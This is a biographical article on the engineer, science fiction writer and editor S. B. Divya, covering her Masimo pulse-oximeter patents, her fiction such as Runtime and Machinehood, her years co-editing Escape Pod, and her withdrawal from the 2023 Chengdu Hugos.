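# S. B. Divya: engineer, science fiction writer and editor

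## Education and engineering career

S. B. Divya is the pen name of Divya Srinivasan Breed, an American electrical engineer who began publishing science fiction in 2014 and later co-edited *Escape Pod*, a weekly podcast of science fiction stories. She was born in Pondicherry, India, around 1976, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Divya, S B*, and moved to the United States with her parents at the age of five. In *Q&A with S.B. Divya*, on The Astounding Analog Companion, the blog of the magazine *Analog*, she describes her pen name as her legal American name written in the Tamil style. Tamil speakers commonly attach their father's given name to their own, often as an initial, according to Nameberry's *Tamil Baby Names Honor Heritage*. Divya is her given name, and the S stands for Srinivasan, her father's given name. By custom, she would have replaced the S with the initial of her husband's given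 name when she married, but she kept it and added his surname, Breed. She is "still ambivalent about" this compromise, according to Wikipedia's *S. B. Divya*.

### From astrophysics to signal processing

Divya told the Indian magazine eShe in 2020 that a school project on the life cycle of stars drew her to astrophysics. On the novelist Mary Robinette Kowal's website, she recalls taking several classes at the University of Minnesota in her last year of high school, including a graduate-level linguistics course. She then entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to major in physics and astronomy.

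She left the subject about halfway through and has given two explanations for the change. She told eShe that she had already moved to engineering when she found that Caltech had an interdisciplinary department in computation and neuroscience, where she could combine physics, biology and electrical engineering. Computational neuroscience uses all three to study the brain as a system that processes information. She called the major "a perfect fit."

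Two years later, in episode 408 of the engineering podcast *Embedded*, she gave a less tidy account, saying her reasons were complicated and not all good. When the hosts joked that astrophysics offers about a job and a half, she agreed that the shortage of jobs had been a big reason. Her father was a professor of strategic management, and the family had moved every six or seven years until he got tenure. She did not want that life for herself. She liked the technology industry's job security and pay, and she credits that pay with letting her move later into writing, which she expected to bring in $10,000 a year if she was lucky.

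The two versions are compatible, since one is about what drew her to the new major and the other about what put her off the old one. By then, Divya had already put off a writing career for financial reasons. She says in Platform's *Contingency Plans for the Apocalypse* that she had wanted to be a science fiction writer since her teens, but it "didn't seem practical," so science and engineering came first.

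She graduated in 1996, a date the Caltech Alumni Association also gives. Her own biography (Divya, 2025) mentions one Caltech degree, in computational neuroscience. TechLit, a Caltech literary club, lists her as an alumna in both physics and computational neuroscience, probably because she started in physics rather than because she had a double major.

After some time in industry, she took what she calls a brief break for a master's degree in signal processing and digital communications at the University of California San Diego. Signal processing uses mathematics and engineering to extract useful information from measurements of things such as sound, radio waves or light. A typical problem is recovering a faint, regular signal from a noisy recording. Digital communications deals with sending information as bits so that the receiver can reconstruct it even when some of it arrives damaged.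 Divya considers this degree more engineering than science. For years it was closer to her daily work than her undergraduate neuroscience was, though by 2020 the popularity of machine learning had given her more use for what she learned as an undergraduate.

### Employers and fields

Divya told Embedded that her first college internship was at Medtronic and her first job was at Masimo. Both companies make medical devices, and they are the only two she names in her accounts of her career. A biography in Literary Hub's *How Long Are We Really Going to Distinguish Between Humans, Cyborgs* lists her fields as pattern recognition, machine intelligence, high-speed communications, digital music and medical devices. In Continuous Revelations' *S. B. Divya Interview* (2021), she also mentions semiconductors.

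Few of these jobs have known dates. Lightspeed's author page, *S.B. Divya*, written around 2016, describes her work designing high-speed communications systems. In 2018 she said she had spent a lot of time on machine learning and pattern recognition systems, and in 2022 people were still offering her data science work. The Masimo job is the exception because it left a public technical record.

### The Masimo pulse indicator

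A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen and pulse rate by shining red and infrared light through a finger. The light sources sit over the fingernail, and a detector under the fingertip measures how much of each colour gets through. Blood absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the monitor can convert the ratio of red to infrared into an oxygen level. The same light can be used to measure the pulse, because each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger. A plot of that blood volume over time shows a wave with a short, steep rise and a fall three or four times as long.

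Most monitors beep with every pulse. Al Ali, Breed and Novak, in *Pulse oximetry pulse indicator*, US patent 6,606,511, set out to make that beep more trustworthy. Engineers already had two ways of producing it, each with its own fault:

- The monitor can beep whenever it recognises a pulse in the shape of the wave. This picks up an irregular heartbeat. But when the patient moves, the movement distorts the wave too, and the monitor beeps for pulses that never happened.
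- The monitor can beep in time with the average pulse rate. Averaging smooths out the effect of movement, but it smooths out irregular heartbeats as well, so the beep stays even when the heart does not.

The invention uses two measurements to judge how distorted the wave is, and changes the rule for beeping accordingly. For the first, a filter continually adjusts itself to reproduce the infrared signal from the red one. If both signals behave as the theory of the device predicts, the filter's output closely matches the infrared signal; a large difference is a sign of bad data. The second measurement is the fraction of the last 6.4 seconds (400 samples at 62.5 per second) that consists of recognisable pulses. At 75 beats a minute, that period holds eight beats, so if movement ruins two of them, the fraction drops from 1 to 0.75.

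The processor smooths both measurements by mixing each new value with the previous result. It then compares the raw and smoothed values with set thresholds, which differ for adults and newborns, to determine whether there is distortion.

Meanwhile the processor looks for the next pulse in a much shorter window of 19 samples, which delays the beep after each pulse by 19 ÷ 62.5 = 0.304 seconds. This length is a compromise, because a longer window would show more of the wave and make a pulse easier to recognise but would delay the beep further. The processor compares the window's middle sample with the first and last, each nine samples away, to measure how steeply the wave rises and falls. Three shapes count as a pulse: a sharp downward edge, a symmetrical peak, and a peak followed by a gradual decline. The tests are stricter when the wave is clean than when it is distorted.

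A matching shape is not enough by itself. Some minimum time must also have passed since the last beep, and this is where the average pulse rate comes in. With a clean wave the minimum is only 10 samples, or 0.16 seconds. That would allow 375 beats a minute, so in practice the shape of the wave controls the beep and an early heartbeat sounds early. With a distorted wave the minimum rises to 80% of the expected time between beats:

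minimum gap in samples = 0.8 × 62.5 × 60 ÷ pulse rate = 3000 ÷ pulse rate

At 75 beats a minute this comes to 40 samples, or 0.64 seconds, out of a normal interval of 0.8 seconds. A jolt of the hand 0.3 seconds after a beat can no longer set off a beep.

Even in the distorted state, the device beeps only if it finds something in the wave that resembles a pulse, whereas a beep timed purely to an average could continue for a while after the pulse had gone. The same calculation also means that if a moving patient has a real early heartbeat inside the 0.64 seconds, the monitor will not beep for it.

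Al Ali and colleagues add a visual version. Below the ordinary wave, the screen shows a flat line with a vertical spike at each pulse. The taller the spike, the higher the confidence in the displayed oxygen level and pulse rate. The spikes help because a monitor designed to cope with movement may still calculate the right numbers when the wave is distorted. The patent includes three sample screens. The first pairs a clean wave with tall spikes, which are somewhat redundant there. The second pairs a badly distorted wave with tall spikes, so a nurse could still rely on the numbers. In the third, the wave is equally distorted but the spikes shrink halfway across, warning that the numbers have become doubtful. The volume of the beep or the colour of the display could also indicate confidence.

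### The patent family

Divya's co-inventors on this patent were Ammar Al Ali and Jerome J. Novak. The patent does not list the three inventors' contributions separately, so it is unclear which parts were hers. The inventors claimed priority from a provisional application filed on January 7, 1999, less than three years after she left Caltech.

Trea's patent listing, *Divya S. Breed*, shows six granted patents under her name, all belonging to Masimo and all with Al Ali as the first inventor.

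| US patent | Title | Issued |
|---|---|---|
| 6,606,511 | Pulse oximetry pulse indicator | August 12, 2003 |
| 6,684,090 | Pulse oximetry data confidence indicator | January 27, 2004 |
| 6,996,427 | Pulse oximetry data confidence indicator | February 7, 2006 |
| 7,024,233 | Pulse oximetry data confidence indicator | April 4, 2006 |
| 8,046,040 | Pulse oximetry data confidence indicator | October 25, 2011 |
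| 9,636,055 | Pulse and confidence indicator displayed proximate plethysmograph | May 2, 2017 |

The five later patents and a seventh, 10,130,289, all claim priority from the first. Companies often file further claims on an old idea for many years, so counting these patents as six or seven separate inventions would be a mistake, and the 2017 date is not evidence that she was still at Masimo then.

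One online biography describes her oximetry patents as antecedents of the iSpO2, a Masimo pulse oximeter for home use, but cites no source. The connection is plausible because the company and the technology are the same, but Masimo has made many oximeters, and this one may not be based on her pulse indicator.

### How long she worked as an engineer

Divya worked as both an electrical engineer and an author for about seven years, although she writes in her current biography that she "worked for twenty years as an electrical engineer before becoming an author." Magazines have reprinted that line for years.

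Her first published story came out in June 2014. In a conversation from 2016 or 2017, in the Caltech Alumni Association's *David Brin and Divya Srinivasan Breed*, she laughed that her first cheque for writing "wasn't nearly what I make as an engineer." She was working in technology while she planned and drafted her novel *Machinehood* in 2016 and 2017, according to Purple Pencil Project's *Writing has always recharged me…*. A 2017 interview published by Apex Book Company describes her as still an engineer after twenty years. When an award nomination arrived in 2018, she read the email at the office and had to step outside to celebrate, as she recalled in a 2023 post on *S.B. Divya's Blog*. The same year she told The Astounding Analog Companion that she had been an engineer for her "entire professional life," but according to the biography printed under that interview, she was an engineer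 for twenty years "before becoming an author."

The twenty-year figure seems to date from 2016. It already appears in Writer's Digest's author page, *S.B. Divya*, which presents her as the author of the novella *Runtime*, published that May. The figure is correct counting from her graduation in 1996. If "author" means someone with a published book, the whole sentence was roughly true when it first appeared, but it became outdated because she kept working as an engineer.

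Divya worked as an engineer until early 2021. In an Embedded interview released on March 31, 2022, she said that she had continued engineering work up to the beginning of "last year." In September 2021, she told Continuous Revelations that she had worked in electrical engineering "until very recently." Her engineering career therefore lasted nearly 25 years, minus the break for her master's degree.

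In an interview, Divya said illness was the only reason she had not returned to work in technology. She fell ill at the beginning of 2021, developed long COVID, and by her account could no longer juggle several jobs at once. This does not quite explain why she stopped in the first place, and in the same interview she described herself as semi-retired from technology and focusing on her writing. But she had liked doing both jobs part-time because they used different parts of her brain, and she said she really wished she could accept the data science work that people kept offering her. Her website still introduces her as "Author. Editor. Engineer."

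## From first stories to Runtime and the collection

Divya wrote her first science fiction story in eighth grade, for an English assignment in which pupils swapped and criticised each other's work. Hers stopped on a cliffhanger. Her partner told her this was not an ending and she needed to write the rest, so she kept going. When the friend moved to Texas, Divya sent new chapters by post as 30-page printouts, she told Embedded. At Caltech she wrote a novella, and then a short story for a creative writing class whose professor did not allow genre fiction. The professor loved the story, but Divya has no copy because it disappeared on a Caltech server.

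After her sophomore year, Divya finished no fiction for nearly twenty years, according to her interview with The Astounding Analog Companion. During that time she told anecdotes on the blogging site LiveJournal and filled notebooks with the first five pages of stories, but she thought of fiction as something to do in retirement.

### An hour a night

Divya has dated her change of mind to both 2012 and 2013. In the more detailed version, she decided in 2012 not to wait for retirement, took an online course in writing science fiction and fantasy in early 2013, and wrote her first full short story for it. She calls the school "Gotham University" in both interviews, but almost certainly means Gotham Writers Workshop, a New York school that teaches this subject online. The course had no fixed hours, so she could work on it at lunch or while a long simulation ran at the office.

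She first submitted a story to a magazine in September 2013 and received a round of rejections. In February 2014 she made her first sale, "Strange Attractors," which *Daily Science Fiction* published that June. It is flash fiction, a story usually under about 1,000 words. Her second publication, "The Egg" (2015), was also flash fiction and appeared in the scientific journal *Nature*, which runs a one-page story of 800 to 900 words at the back of the issue. She had started out as a physics major and was amused to get into *Nature* as a fiction writer. A few years later, she told the Caltech Alumni Association that she had cashed her first cheque for writing but still had it framed on her wall.

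Divya made her first sale about a year after the course. She attributes this partly to luck and partly to having waited so long, because the stories she wrote in her teens and early twenties lacked the personal weight that two more decades gave her.

Divya had a toddler and a full-time job when she began writing. In Zorba Books' *Sci-fi and Fantasy Fiction Star Author*, she says that she set aside an hour every night after her husband and daughter had gone to bed. She used the hour for reading, research and revision as well as writing. Short stories suited this routine because she could finish them, and finishing many of them taught her the craft faster than one novel would have. From 2015 she also learned from other people's mistakes as a slush reader, sorting unsolicited submissions for *Escape Pod*. She brought her approach to revision from engineering, telling Johnson (2017), in *Interview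 with Author S.B. Divya*, that a story, like software or hardware, goes through many revisions and still won't be perfect, so you fix the obvious bugs and make the next one better.

Her engineer's salary let her write simply because she felt like it, which she calls "a luxury and a privilege." She still became discouraged. One August she bet another writer that she would not publish another story that year, and within a week a publisher accepted her novella *Runtime*. She doesn't give the year, but it must have been 2015, the only August between the first draft and the book's publication.

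### Runtime

Tor.com published *Runtime* in May 2016. Its heroine, Marmeg Guinto, enters the Minerva Sierra Challenge, a race across the Sierra Nevada for people with cybernetic enhancements. Her rivals have corporate sponsors. Marmeg is talented at programming implants but has very little money, so she has built her equipment from parts that richer people threw away. She has also spent the money her mother wanted her to use for nursing school, according to Variety's *Film News Roundup* (2018). Winning is her only chance of a better life for herself and her younger brothers. Then some of her equipment fails in the mountains, and she gets an offer to win dishonestly.

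The race takes place in a United States that is hostile to immigrants. According to Johnson's summary, the government charges them very high fees for licences to offset the cost of public services they use but may not have paid taxes towards. Poor families therefore have to save up for legal status. Lack of money also holds Marmeg back in the race, because talent is not enough against runners who can buy better legs.

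Divya told Embedded that she wrote the novella in November 2014, when President Obama "had just signed DACA, the Dreamers Act." Obama actually announced an expansion of DACA that month, which the courts then blocked. DACA itself, which shields some people who came to the country illegally as children from deportation, is an executive policy from 2012, and the Dream Act is a separate bill that Congress has never passed. Her mention of DACA still supports her dating of the draft, since immigration was in the news that month.

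She was therefore imagining a harsher country when policy seemed to be moving the other way. Six months after publication, Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise to restrict immigration. Divya told Johnson that she spent the first part of 2017 thinking, "I didn't mean to predict this!"

Johnson and some reviewers have called the setting dystopian, but Divya objects to the label. She considers a dystopia as implausible as a utopia, and she told Zorba Books that the social aspects of the book "exist in history or present reality." She has a point, because since 1996 US law has barred most new permanent residents from several federal benefits for their first five years. But if the book's politics already existed, it is harder to explain why she was so surprised when they came closer. She probably expected the trend to continue and misjudged only its speed, as she said in 2022.

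*Runtime* was a finalist for the Nebula Award for best novella, and it also got Divya an agent. Agents normally want a finished novel from a new writer, but she approached them with the novella and told them she had no novel ready. Signing with an agent gave her the confidence to write a novel, and she wanted to give her agent something to sell. Her website directs enquiries about literary rights to Cameron McClure of the Donald Maass Literary Agency, who was also named in the 2018 film deal.

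Divya announced that deal on Twitter on March 27, 2018. The production company Escape Artists had optioned the film and television rights, paying for the exclusive right to buy them within a set period. (The company made *The Equalizer* and is unrelated to the Escape Artists that publishes *Escape Pod*.) Variety reported that a film was in development, with Escape Artists and John Sacchi as producers. The American Bazaar (2018) also covered the deal but mistakenly called *Runtime* a novel and a finalist in the Nebulas' novel category.

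No film or series appears to have come from the option. Options often expire without one, and it is unclear whether this one lapsed or the producers renewed it. Her website now lists a different agency for film and television rights, but she may have changed agencies for reasons unrelated to *Runtime*.

### Bodies and machines in the short stories

Divya thinks that many people are already cyborgs. In an interview with *Uncanny Magazine*, she lists pacemakers, titanium bone replacements and implanted drug pumps, and adds that even ordinary medicines are products of biochemical engineering. She first came across the idea at Caltech, where researchers were using computer chips and wireless communications for motor control. In *Runtime* she combined it with her later observation that some people will gladly put electronics under their skin for novelty. In her short stories, though, characters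 mostly need the technology to live, and it tends to hurt or break down.

The body disappears almost completely in "Loss of Signal," which Tor.com published in August 2018. Toby Benson, a 19-year-old from a poor Chicago family, is flying around the moon as a spacecraft. A nerve disease was killing him, so at 16 he let engineers transfer his mind to a machine. SciFi Mind's *Contingency Plans for the Apocalypse by S.B. Divya* describes this as offloading his consciousness, but the story leaves open whether his living brain is on board.

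Toby can see and hear, and he speaks by turning thoughts into text. He should not be able to feel cold, but he does, in fingers and bones that he no longer has. The mission's doctor suspects sensory deprivation. Hearing his mother read old adventure books over the radio helps most. Then the moon cuts off the signal for half an hour. Ten minutes into the silence, Toby must either fire his engines to enter orbit or let the moon's gravity send him home. He stops grieving for his old body and considers what the new one can do: "But I wasn't helpless. I was a rocket." He fires the engines and sleeps through the remaining twenty minutes.

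Divya makes one mistake with the trajectory. Mission control's fallback supposedly means giving up on circumnavigating the moon, but as a reader named Kell Brigan pointed out in the comments, a ship that swings back to Earth this way has already gone most of the way around. Toby would instead miss the chance to orbit the moon the way Apollo 8 did. The mistake doesn't change the stakes, since his mission is meant to show that people like him can crew spacecraft without waiting for artificial intelligence.

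Tor.com, now called Reactor, published "Microbiota and the Masses: A Love Story" in January 2017 and still has it online. Its main character, Moena Sivaram, is a wealthy scientist in Bangalore who is made ill by the city's air and water and uses her house as an assistive device. The house is airtight and full of soil, plants and carefully chosen bacteria, and its windows filter out particles smaller than a virus. She has not touched another person in over five years. When a window fails, she falls for Rahul, the engineer who repairs it, and joins his volunteer group under a false name to help clean up a polluted lake.

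She brings new microbes home from each meeting. Her joints swell, her skin breaks out in sores, and the plants begin to yellow, because her health and the house's depend on the same bacteria. "Fix the house, fix yourself," she thinks. She engineers a bacterium to digest the plastics in the lake, pours half of it into her own water supply and half into the lake, and collapses. Rahul discovers who she is and leaves. He comes back after tests show that the lake is recovering, and she puts a little of her soil on his tongue as his "first inoculation," because his body must adapt to her house if they are to live together.

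The happy ending leaves a serious problem unaddressed. Moena releases an untested organism into public water, expecting it to spread through the guts of the city's people and animals. She hears her old adviser's voice in her head calling this dangerous, but does it anyway. The experiment works, Rahul forgives the false name, and nobody holds her to account for the release.

Divya took more care over the microbiology. She had planned to use archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, but switched to a bacterium after a scientist in the field told her that archaea could not function in fresh water. Many archaea do live in lakes, but the scientist may have meant a particular kind.

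The help these characters get depends on how much money they have. Moena can afford to build a sealed world, while Marmeg has to search the rubbish. Toby's mother washed dishes on double shifts and sometimes could not pay her share for his pain medication. He got his new body only because the space programme had a use for him.

"Contingency Plans for the Apocalypse," in the January–February 2018 issue of *Uncanny*, has the least exotic technology of the group. It is set in a future Arizona that has outlawed abortion. The narrator, who has poor eyesight and wears a prosthesis, has stayed there with a partner, Chula, to help women get abortions in secret. They have two children, and their escape plan relies on Chula, a four-time triathlete. When a bullet meant for the narrator kills Chula, the narrator, whom nobody expected to survive, has to get the children out.

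Guran (2018), in *Paula Guran Reviews Short Fiction*, a column in the trade magazine *Locus*, praised the story as poignant and fast-paced. Jodie Baker, reviewing "Contingency Plans for the Apocalypse" for the site SFF Reviews, valued that Divya lets the narrator be honest about the practical difficulties and still live. Baker also took the narrator's lack of a name as a reminder that disabled people are often missing from dystopian fiction, though this may read too much into it, since many first-person narrators are unnamed.

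Divya based the story on a fear of her own. She is severely short-sighted, and she had long wondered how she would manage in a disaster with thick glasses, or with contact lenses she had to take out every day. Surgically implanted lenses have made her feel safer, but she knows they could fail too. She wrote the first draft in two days. She used short, choppy sentences in the action scenes to match the movement, a style she had worked out years earlier in a LiveJournal post about a mountain bike ride.

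"Nava" (2017) is set furthest from the present. Nava, a remote descendant of humans who uses the pronouns "e" and "eir," is trying to form a new body with help from a being called a Maker. The attempts hurt, and Nava keeps collapsing into ooze until e learns to embrace the pain. Toby's mother gives him sterner advice, to "buckle down and push through," but this does little to help him with the cold until he starts thinking of himself as a rocket. In both stories, the pain comes with the change, and neither character finds a cure for it.

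Divya tried the idea without machines in "An Unexpected Boon," a fantasy that *Apex Magazine* published in 2017. Kalyani, a 12-year-old in ancient India, counts things, hates being touched and has trouble reading people. A sage's gift makes it easier for her to deal with others, much as a good assistive device might. Her brother had hoped it would make her normal, but she tells him, "I will always be myself."

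In "Soft We Wake," from the January–February 2019 issue of *Analog*, people come out of hibernation into a future that confuses them. Stories with this premise often have young or adventurous heroes, and Divya wanted to see how a different kind of person would cope. She started the story in 2015 as flash fiction about an older person who feels displaced by technology, and returned to it two years later to add a theme of companionship. Though a technophile herself, she was thinking of friends and relatives who are frightened by how fast things change.

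### The 2019 collection

Hachette India published *Contingency Plans for the Apocalypse and Other Possible Situations* on August 25, 2019. The book has fourteen stories, including "Strange Attractors," *Runtime* and most of the stories above. According to Author Wars' *Soft We Wake*, it came out as a paperback priced at 399 rupees, then less than $6.

SciFi Mind admires the range of the prose, from lush description to stripped-down action, and finds that nearly every story centers on a choice that could change the character's life. In "Dusty Old Things," a mother with a background in satellite communications hears from a version of herself in a parallel universe who put a big project first. The review probably appeared several years after the collection, since it mentions *Meru*, a novel from 2023. On the website StoryGraph, the reader speculativebecky gave the collection five stars and liked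 its queer and disabled characters and its futures in which biotechnology has remade humanity.

Both reviewers are enthusiasts, and one is just a reader who left a rating, so this is weak evidence of how the book was received. Opinions were more mixed when the stories first came out. In the Tor.com comments on "Loss of Signal," one reader gave it two stars and complained about the resolution and the orbital mechanics, another found it anticlimactic that Toby sleeps through the last stretch, and a third wanted a series of books about him.

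## Escape Pod, award nominations and the 2023 Hugo withdrawal

By the time the collection came out, Divya had spent four years choosing stories for *Escape Pod*. Serah Eley founded the podcast in 2005 and at first bought only reprints, mostly from print magazines. The show later added original stories, as well as book and film reviews. In 2022 Divya told Embedded that it had dropped everything except fiction and now concentrated on "one cool short story every week," sometimes spreading a longer reprint over several episodes. Steffen, in *The Best of Escape Pod 2017*, counts 52 stories in the year Divya became co-editor. He adds that a sale to *Escape Pod* helped writers qualify for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA), the professional association whose members vote on the Nebula Awards.

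### From slush reader to co-editor

Divya had published two pieces of flash fiction and knew very little about publishing when she joined Escape Pod in 2015, as she recalls in her farewell post, *A Shift Change On the Bridge* (2022). Rachael K. Jones, whom she knew from an online writers' group, had asked her to become a slush reader. About a year later the editor, Norm Sherman, offered her the job of assistant editor. She accepted both offers, though each time she wondered whether she could fit the work around her job, her family and her own writing.

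Sherman stepped down in 2017 and offered Divya his position. In the Speculative Literature Foundation's *S. B. Divya on Editorial Gatekeeping*, she remembers answering, "Sure, but I really need help." She asked Mur Lafferty, who had edited *Escape Pod* some years before, to share the job. Lafferty had recently been editing the same company's magazine *Mothership Zeta*, which was on hiatus. Escape Pod's *Editorial Changes At The Pod* (2017) announced the pair that May and named Benjamin C. Kinney the new assistant editor.

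Divya and Lafferty told Six Questions For (2018), a blog that interviews editors, that Kinney and at least one of his associate editors read each submission before it reached them. The editors make the final choice, but only from the stories the assistant editor sends them, so Divya calls the assistant editor the gatekeeper. She and Lafferty were therefore recruiting slush readers from many different backgrounds.

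The co-editors wanted stories of 1,500 to 6,000 words, preferably fun and optimistic. They looked for a strong opening because, in their experience, listeners got bored with slow first pages that magazine readers might tolerate. They were unlikely to accept a story with more than a hint of horror or magic. Divya was quickly put off by typos in the opening paragraphs, which suggested to her that the author had not taken enough time, and by long passages in which characters explain things they already know.

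Slush reading helped her own stories most in the first year, when she had to judge many submissions quickly. She told Embedded that Escape Pod had no effect on her finding an agent. She recommends slush reading to aspiring short story writers but not to aspiring novelists, because a novel is a different kind of work.

### What she wanted to change

As assistant editor, Divya began to see that her background and experiences gave her a different view of some submissions. Other people had given her opportunities, and she wanted to do the same for others. She told eShe in 2020 that the privileges of the job included discovering new writers and making the magazine more diverse.

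Divya approached some writers outside the United States directly because she did not think it was enough to wait for a wider range of authors to submit. Many writers abroad assumed that Americans would not be interested in their work, which she blamed on Hollywood and pop culture. Paying them could also be difficult, since money transfers are not available everywhere. She credits Alasdair Stuart and Marguerite Kenner, who owned the podcast's parent company, with backing her completely. In her farewell post, she argued that campaigns for diverse books also need diverse editors, and described herself as one of the few people of colour and genderfluid people to have edited a major magazine in the field.

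The podcast's special events included Artemis Rising, for women and nonbinary writers, and Black Future Month. It also ran episodes for Diwali and International Non-binary People's Day. Some of this work began before Divya took charge, as Steffen notes that *Escape Pod* was taking part in Artemis Rising "once again" in February 2017, three months before her promotion. Divya gives no figures for how much the mix of authors changed under her and Lafferty, but in 2021 *Escape Pod* was a finalist for an Ignyte Award, which recognises work towards inclusivity in science fiction, fantasy and horror.

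Divya's last day as co-editor of Escape Pod was April 8, 2022. In her farewell post, she wrote that health problems had left her without the energy to "juggle 3 jobs plus family responsibilities." The three jobs were presumably engineering, writing and editing, although by her own account she had stopped engineering a year earlier. On Embedded that spring, she also said that after seven years she wanted back the reading time that Escape Pod had taken up. The novelist Valerie Valdes replaced her.

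### The 2020 anthology

Lafferty and Divya marked the podcast's fifteenth anniversary with *Escape Pod: The Science Fiction Anthology*, which Titan published in 2020. Its fifteen stories include Kameron Hurley's "Citizens of Elsewhere," about a corps of time-traveling midwives, and Sarah Gailey's "Tiger Lawyer Gets It Right," a courtroom drama on an alien planet. In T. Kingfisher's "Report of Dr. Hollowmas on the Incident at Jackrabbit Five," a pedantic AI interviews a reluctant space vet. N. K. Jemisin and Maurice Broaddus imagine futures full of racial tension, and Ken Liu writes about the ties between humans and alien species.

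Reviewers disagree about how many of the anthology's fifteen stories appeared on the podcast. Publishers Weekly's *Escape Pod* (2020) says all of them did, while Portland Book Review's *Escape Pod* says only one did. The book's copyright page does not support *Publishers Weekly*'s claim. The confusion probably arose because the authors had contributed to the podcast, which makes the book look like a greatest-hits collection. Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* calls it a "best-of" anthology "of sorts."

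*Publishers Weekly* found the book diverse and enjoyable, and Skiffy and Fanty especially praised the stories by Broaddus and Jemisin. Penguin Random House's *Escape Pod* page quotes more than a dozen other favourable reviews, many from small blogs. A sales page leaves out less favourable ones, so it is a poor guide to what reviewers thought overall.

### Awards and nominations

Three awards account for most of Divya's honours. SFWA members vote on the Nebulas, readers of the magazine *Locus* vote on the Locus Awards, and members of Worldcon, the World Science Fiction Convention, vote on the Hugos. A different group runs Worldcon in a different city each year. A finalist, often called a nominee, is a work or person on an award's final ballot.

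The fiction categories depend on length. A novelette has 7,500 to 17,500 words and a novella 17,500 to 40,000. *Escape Pod* competes for the Hugo as a semiprozine, a magazine that falls between professional and amateur.

The years below are those in which the awards were given. The Nebula Awards website uses the year of publication instead, so it lists "Two Hands, Wrapped in Gold" under 2022.

| Year | Award | Category | Work | Result | Honour for |
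|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nebula | Novella | *Runtime* | Finalist | Divya |
| 2018 | Hugo | Semiprozine | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Magazine's team |
| 2020 | Hugo | Semiprozine | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Magazine's team |
| 2021 | Hugo | Semiprozine | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Magazine's team |
| 2021 | Hugo | Editor, short form | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Divya and Lafferty |
| 2021 | Ignyte | Fiction podcast | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Magazine's team |
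| 2022 | Nebula | Novel | *Machinehood* | Finalist | Divya |
| 2022 | Locus | First novel | *Machinehood* | Sixth place | Divya |
| 2022 | Hugo | Semiprozine | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Magazine's team |
| 2022 | Hugo | Editor, short form | *Escape Pod* | Finalist | Divya and Lafferty |
| 2023 | Nebula | Novelette | "Two Hands, Wrapped in Gold" | Finalist | Divya |
| 2023 | Locus | Novelette | "Two Hands, Wrapped in Gold" | Second place | Divya |
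| 2023 | Hugo | Novelette | "Two Hands, Wrapped in Gold" | Declined place on ballot | Divya |
| 2025 | Sushila Devi | Book of fiction | *Loka* | Winner | Divya |

Every Hugo nomination Divya accepted was for editing. Neither *Machinehood* nor *Runtime* was a Hugo finalist, though biographies often introduce her as the "Hugo and Nebula nominated author" of both. Divya (2021), in *Double Hugo Award Nomination*, says that the semiprozine nomination belonged to the whole crew and the editor nomination to her and Lafferty jointly. The Ignyte nomination was also shared. Locus' *2021 Ignyte Awards Finalists* (2021) lists seven people, including Divya, followed by "the entire Escape Pod team." Science Fiction Awards Database's *Ignyte Awards 2021* lists *Nightlight Podcast* as the winner.

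Divya had some warning that *Machinehood* might be nominated for a Nebula. SFWA members add works they admire to a public reading list, and she had seen her novel there with a respectable number of votes. This does not guarantee a place on the ballot, but she could tell that people had noticed the book. In *Nebula and Hugo Awards Finalist*, she wrote that she was proud to be the first South Asian finalist for best novel.

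Her only win, the Sushila Devi Award, came from outside the genre. The Shri Ratanlal Foundation in India gives it to a work of fiction by a woman, and chose *Loka* from the books of 2024, according to Millennium Post's *SB Divya wins Sushila Devi Award 2025*. The jury praised the novel for characters who keep their empathy and compassion in a society dominated by technology. In *Sushila Devi Award*, Divya (2025) called the news "wonderfully unexpected."

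### "Two Hands, Wrapped in Gold"

*Uncanny* published this novelette in its May–June 2022 issue. It retells "Rumpelstiltskin," the fairy tale in which a little man spins straw into gold for a miller's daughter and demands her first child in return, unless she can guess his name. Divya was reading the tale to her child when she began to wonder what the man wanted. None of the versions she had seen gave him a motive, so she invented one.

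Her Rumpelstiltskin is Rampalalakshmicharan, or Ram, an immigrant who suffers greatly for his gift. On the reading site BookWyrm, enne describes the story as Rumpelstiltskin "with a side of King Midas," the king whose touch turned everything to gold. Divya set it in the tenth century and researched everyday life from South India to Bavaria. She learned that South India had inpatient hospitals, which she says medieval Europe lacked. She also read about the Chola Empire, but most of that research appears in the story only as hints.

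The hero's name connects the fairy tale to Divya's life. She told *Uncanny Magazine* that being an immigrant child was "a huge piece of myself in the story," and that the way Americans mangled her first and last names had left a strong impression. "Rumpelstiltskin" sounds like how a European might mispronounce "Rampalalakshmicharan." If she intended this, she changed a tale about guessing a stranger's name into one about people who never learned to say it.

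Divya had planned Trudy as a mean sister to another character, Ilsebill, but the personality did not fit, and Trudy became meek and slightly tragic during the writing. Divya says Trudy represents the fear that Ram eventually escapes.

When *Uncanny* asked whether she would want a gift like Ram's, Divya said she found that kind of responsibility very stressful. The closest she had come to it was co-editing *Escape Pod*, which she said had "definitely weighed on" her.

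### Withdrawing from the 2023 Hugos

The 2023 Worldcon took place in Chengdu, China. A few weeks before announcing the finalists, the organisers told Divya that "Two Hands, Wrapped in Gold" was a finalist for best novelette and that *Escape Pod* was again a finalist for best semiprozine. The awards covered work from 2022, and she had co-edited the podcast for the first months of that year. Organisers customarily ask finalists whether they accept, and Divya declined. She made her decision public on July 9, two days after the announcement, according to Fancyclopedia's *2023 Hugos*.

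Divya (2023), in *Withdrawing FROM Hugo Award Nominations*, gives three reasons:

- She believed that the Chinese government had committed mass human rights violations, and possibly genocide, against the Uyghur people in Xinjiang. She had signed a petition the year before against holding the convention in Chengdu.
- She thought that no event as large as Worldcon could be free of government involvement in a country where the state runs so much.
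- One of the guests of honour was the Russian novelist Sergei Lukyanenko, whom she called an apologist for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

She added that she had no ill will towards Chinese fans and writers, many of whom were working under repressive conditions. But she could not in good conscience take part in the convention, including its awards.

File 770's *2023 Hugo Nomination Report Has Unexplained Ineligibility Rulings; Also Reveals Who Declined* refers to her declining two nominations, which is slightly misleading. She withdrew the novelette, but she did not want to take *Escape Pod* off the ballot and only asked the team to remove her name. The podcast remained a finalist without her.

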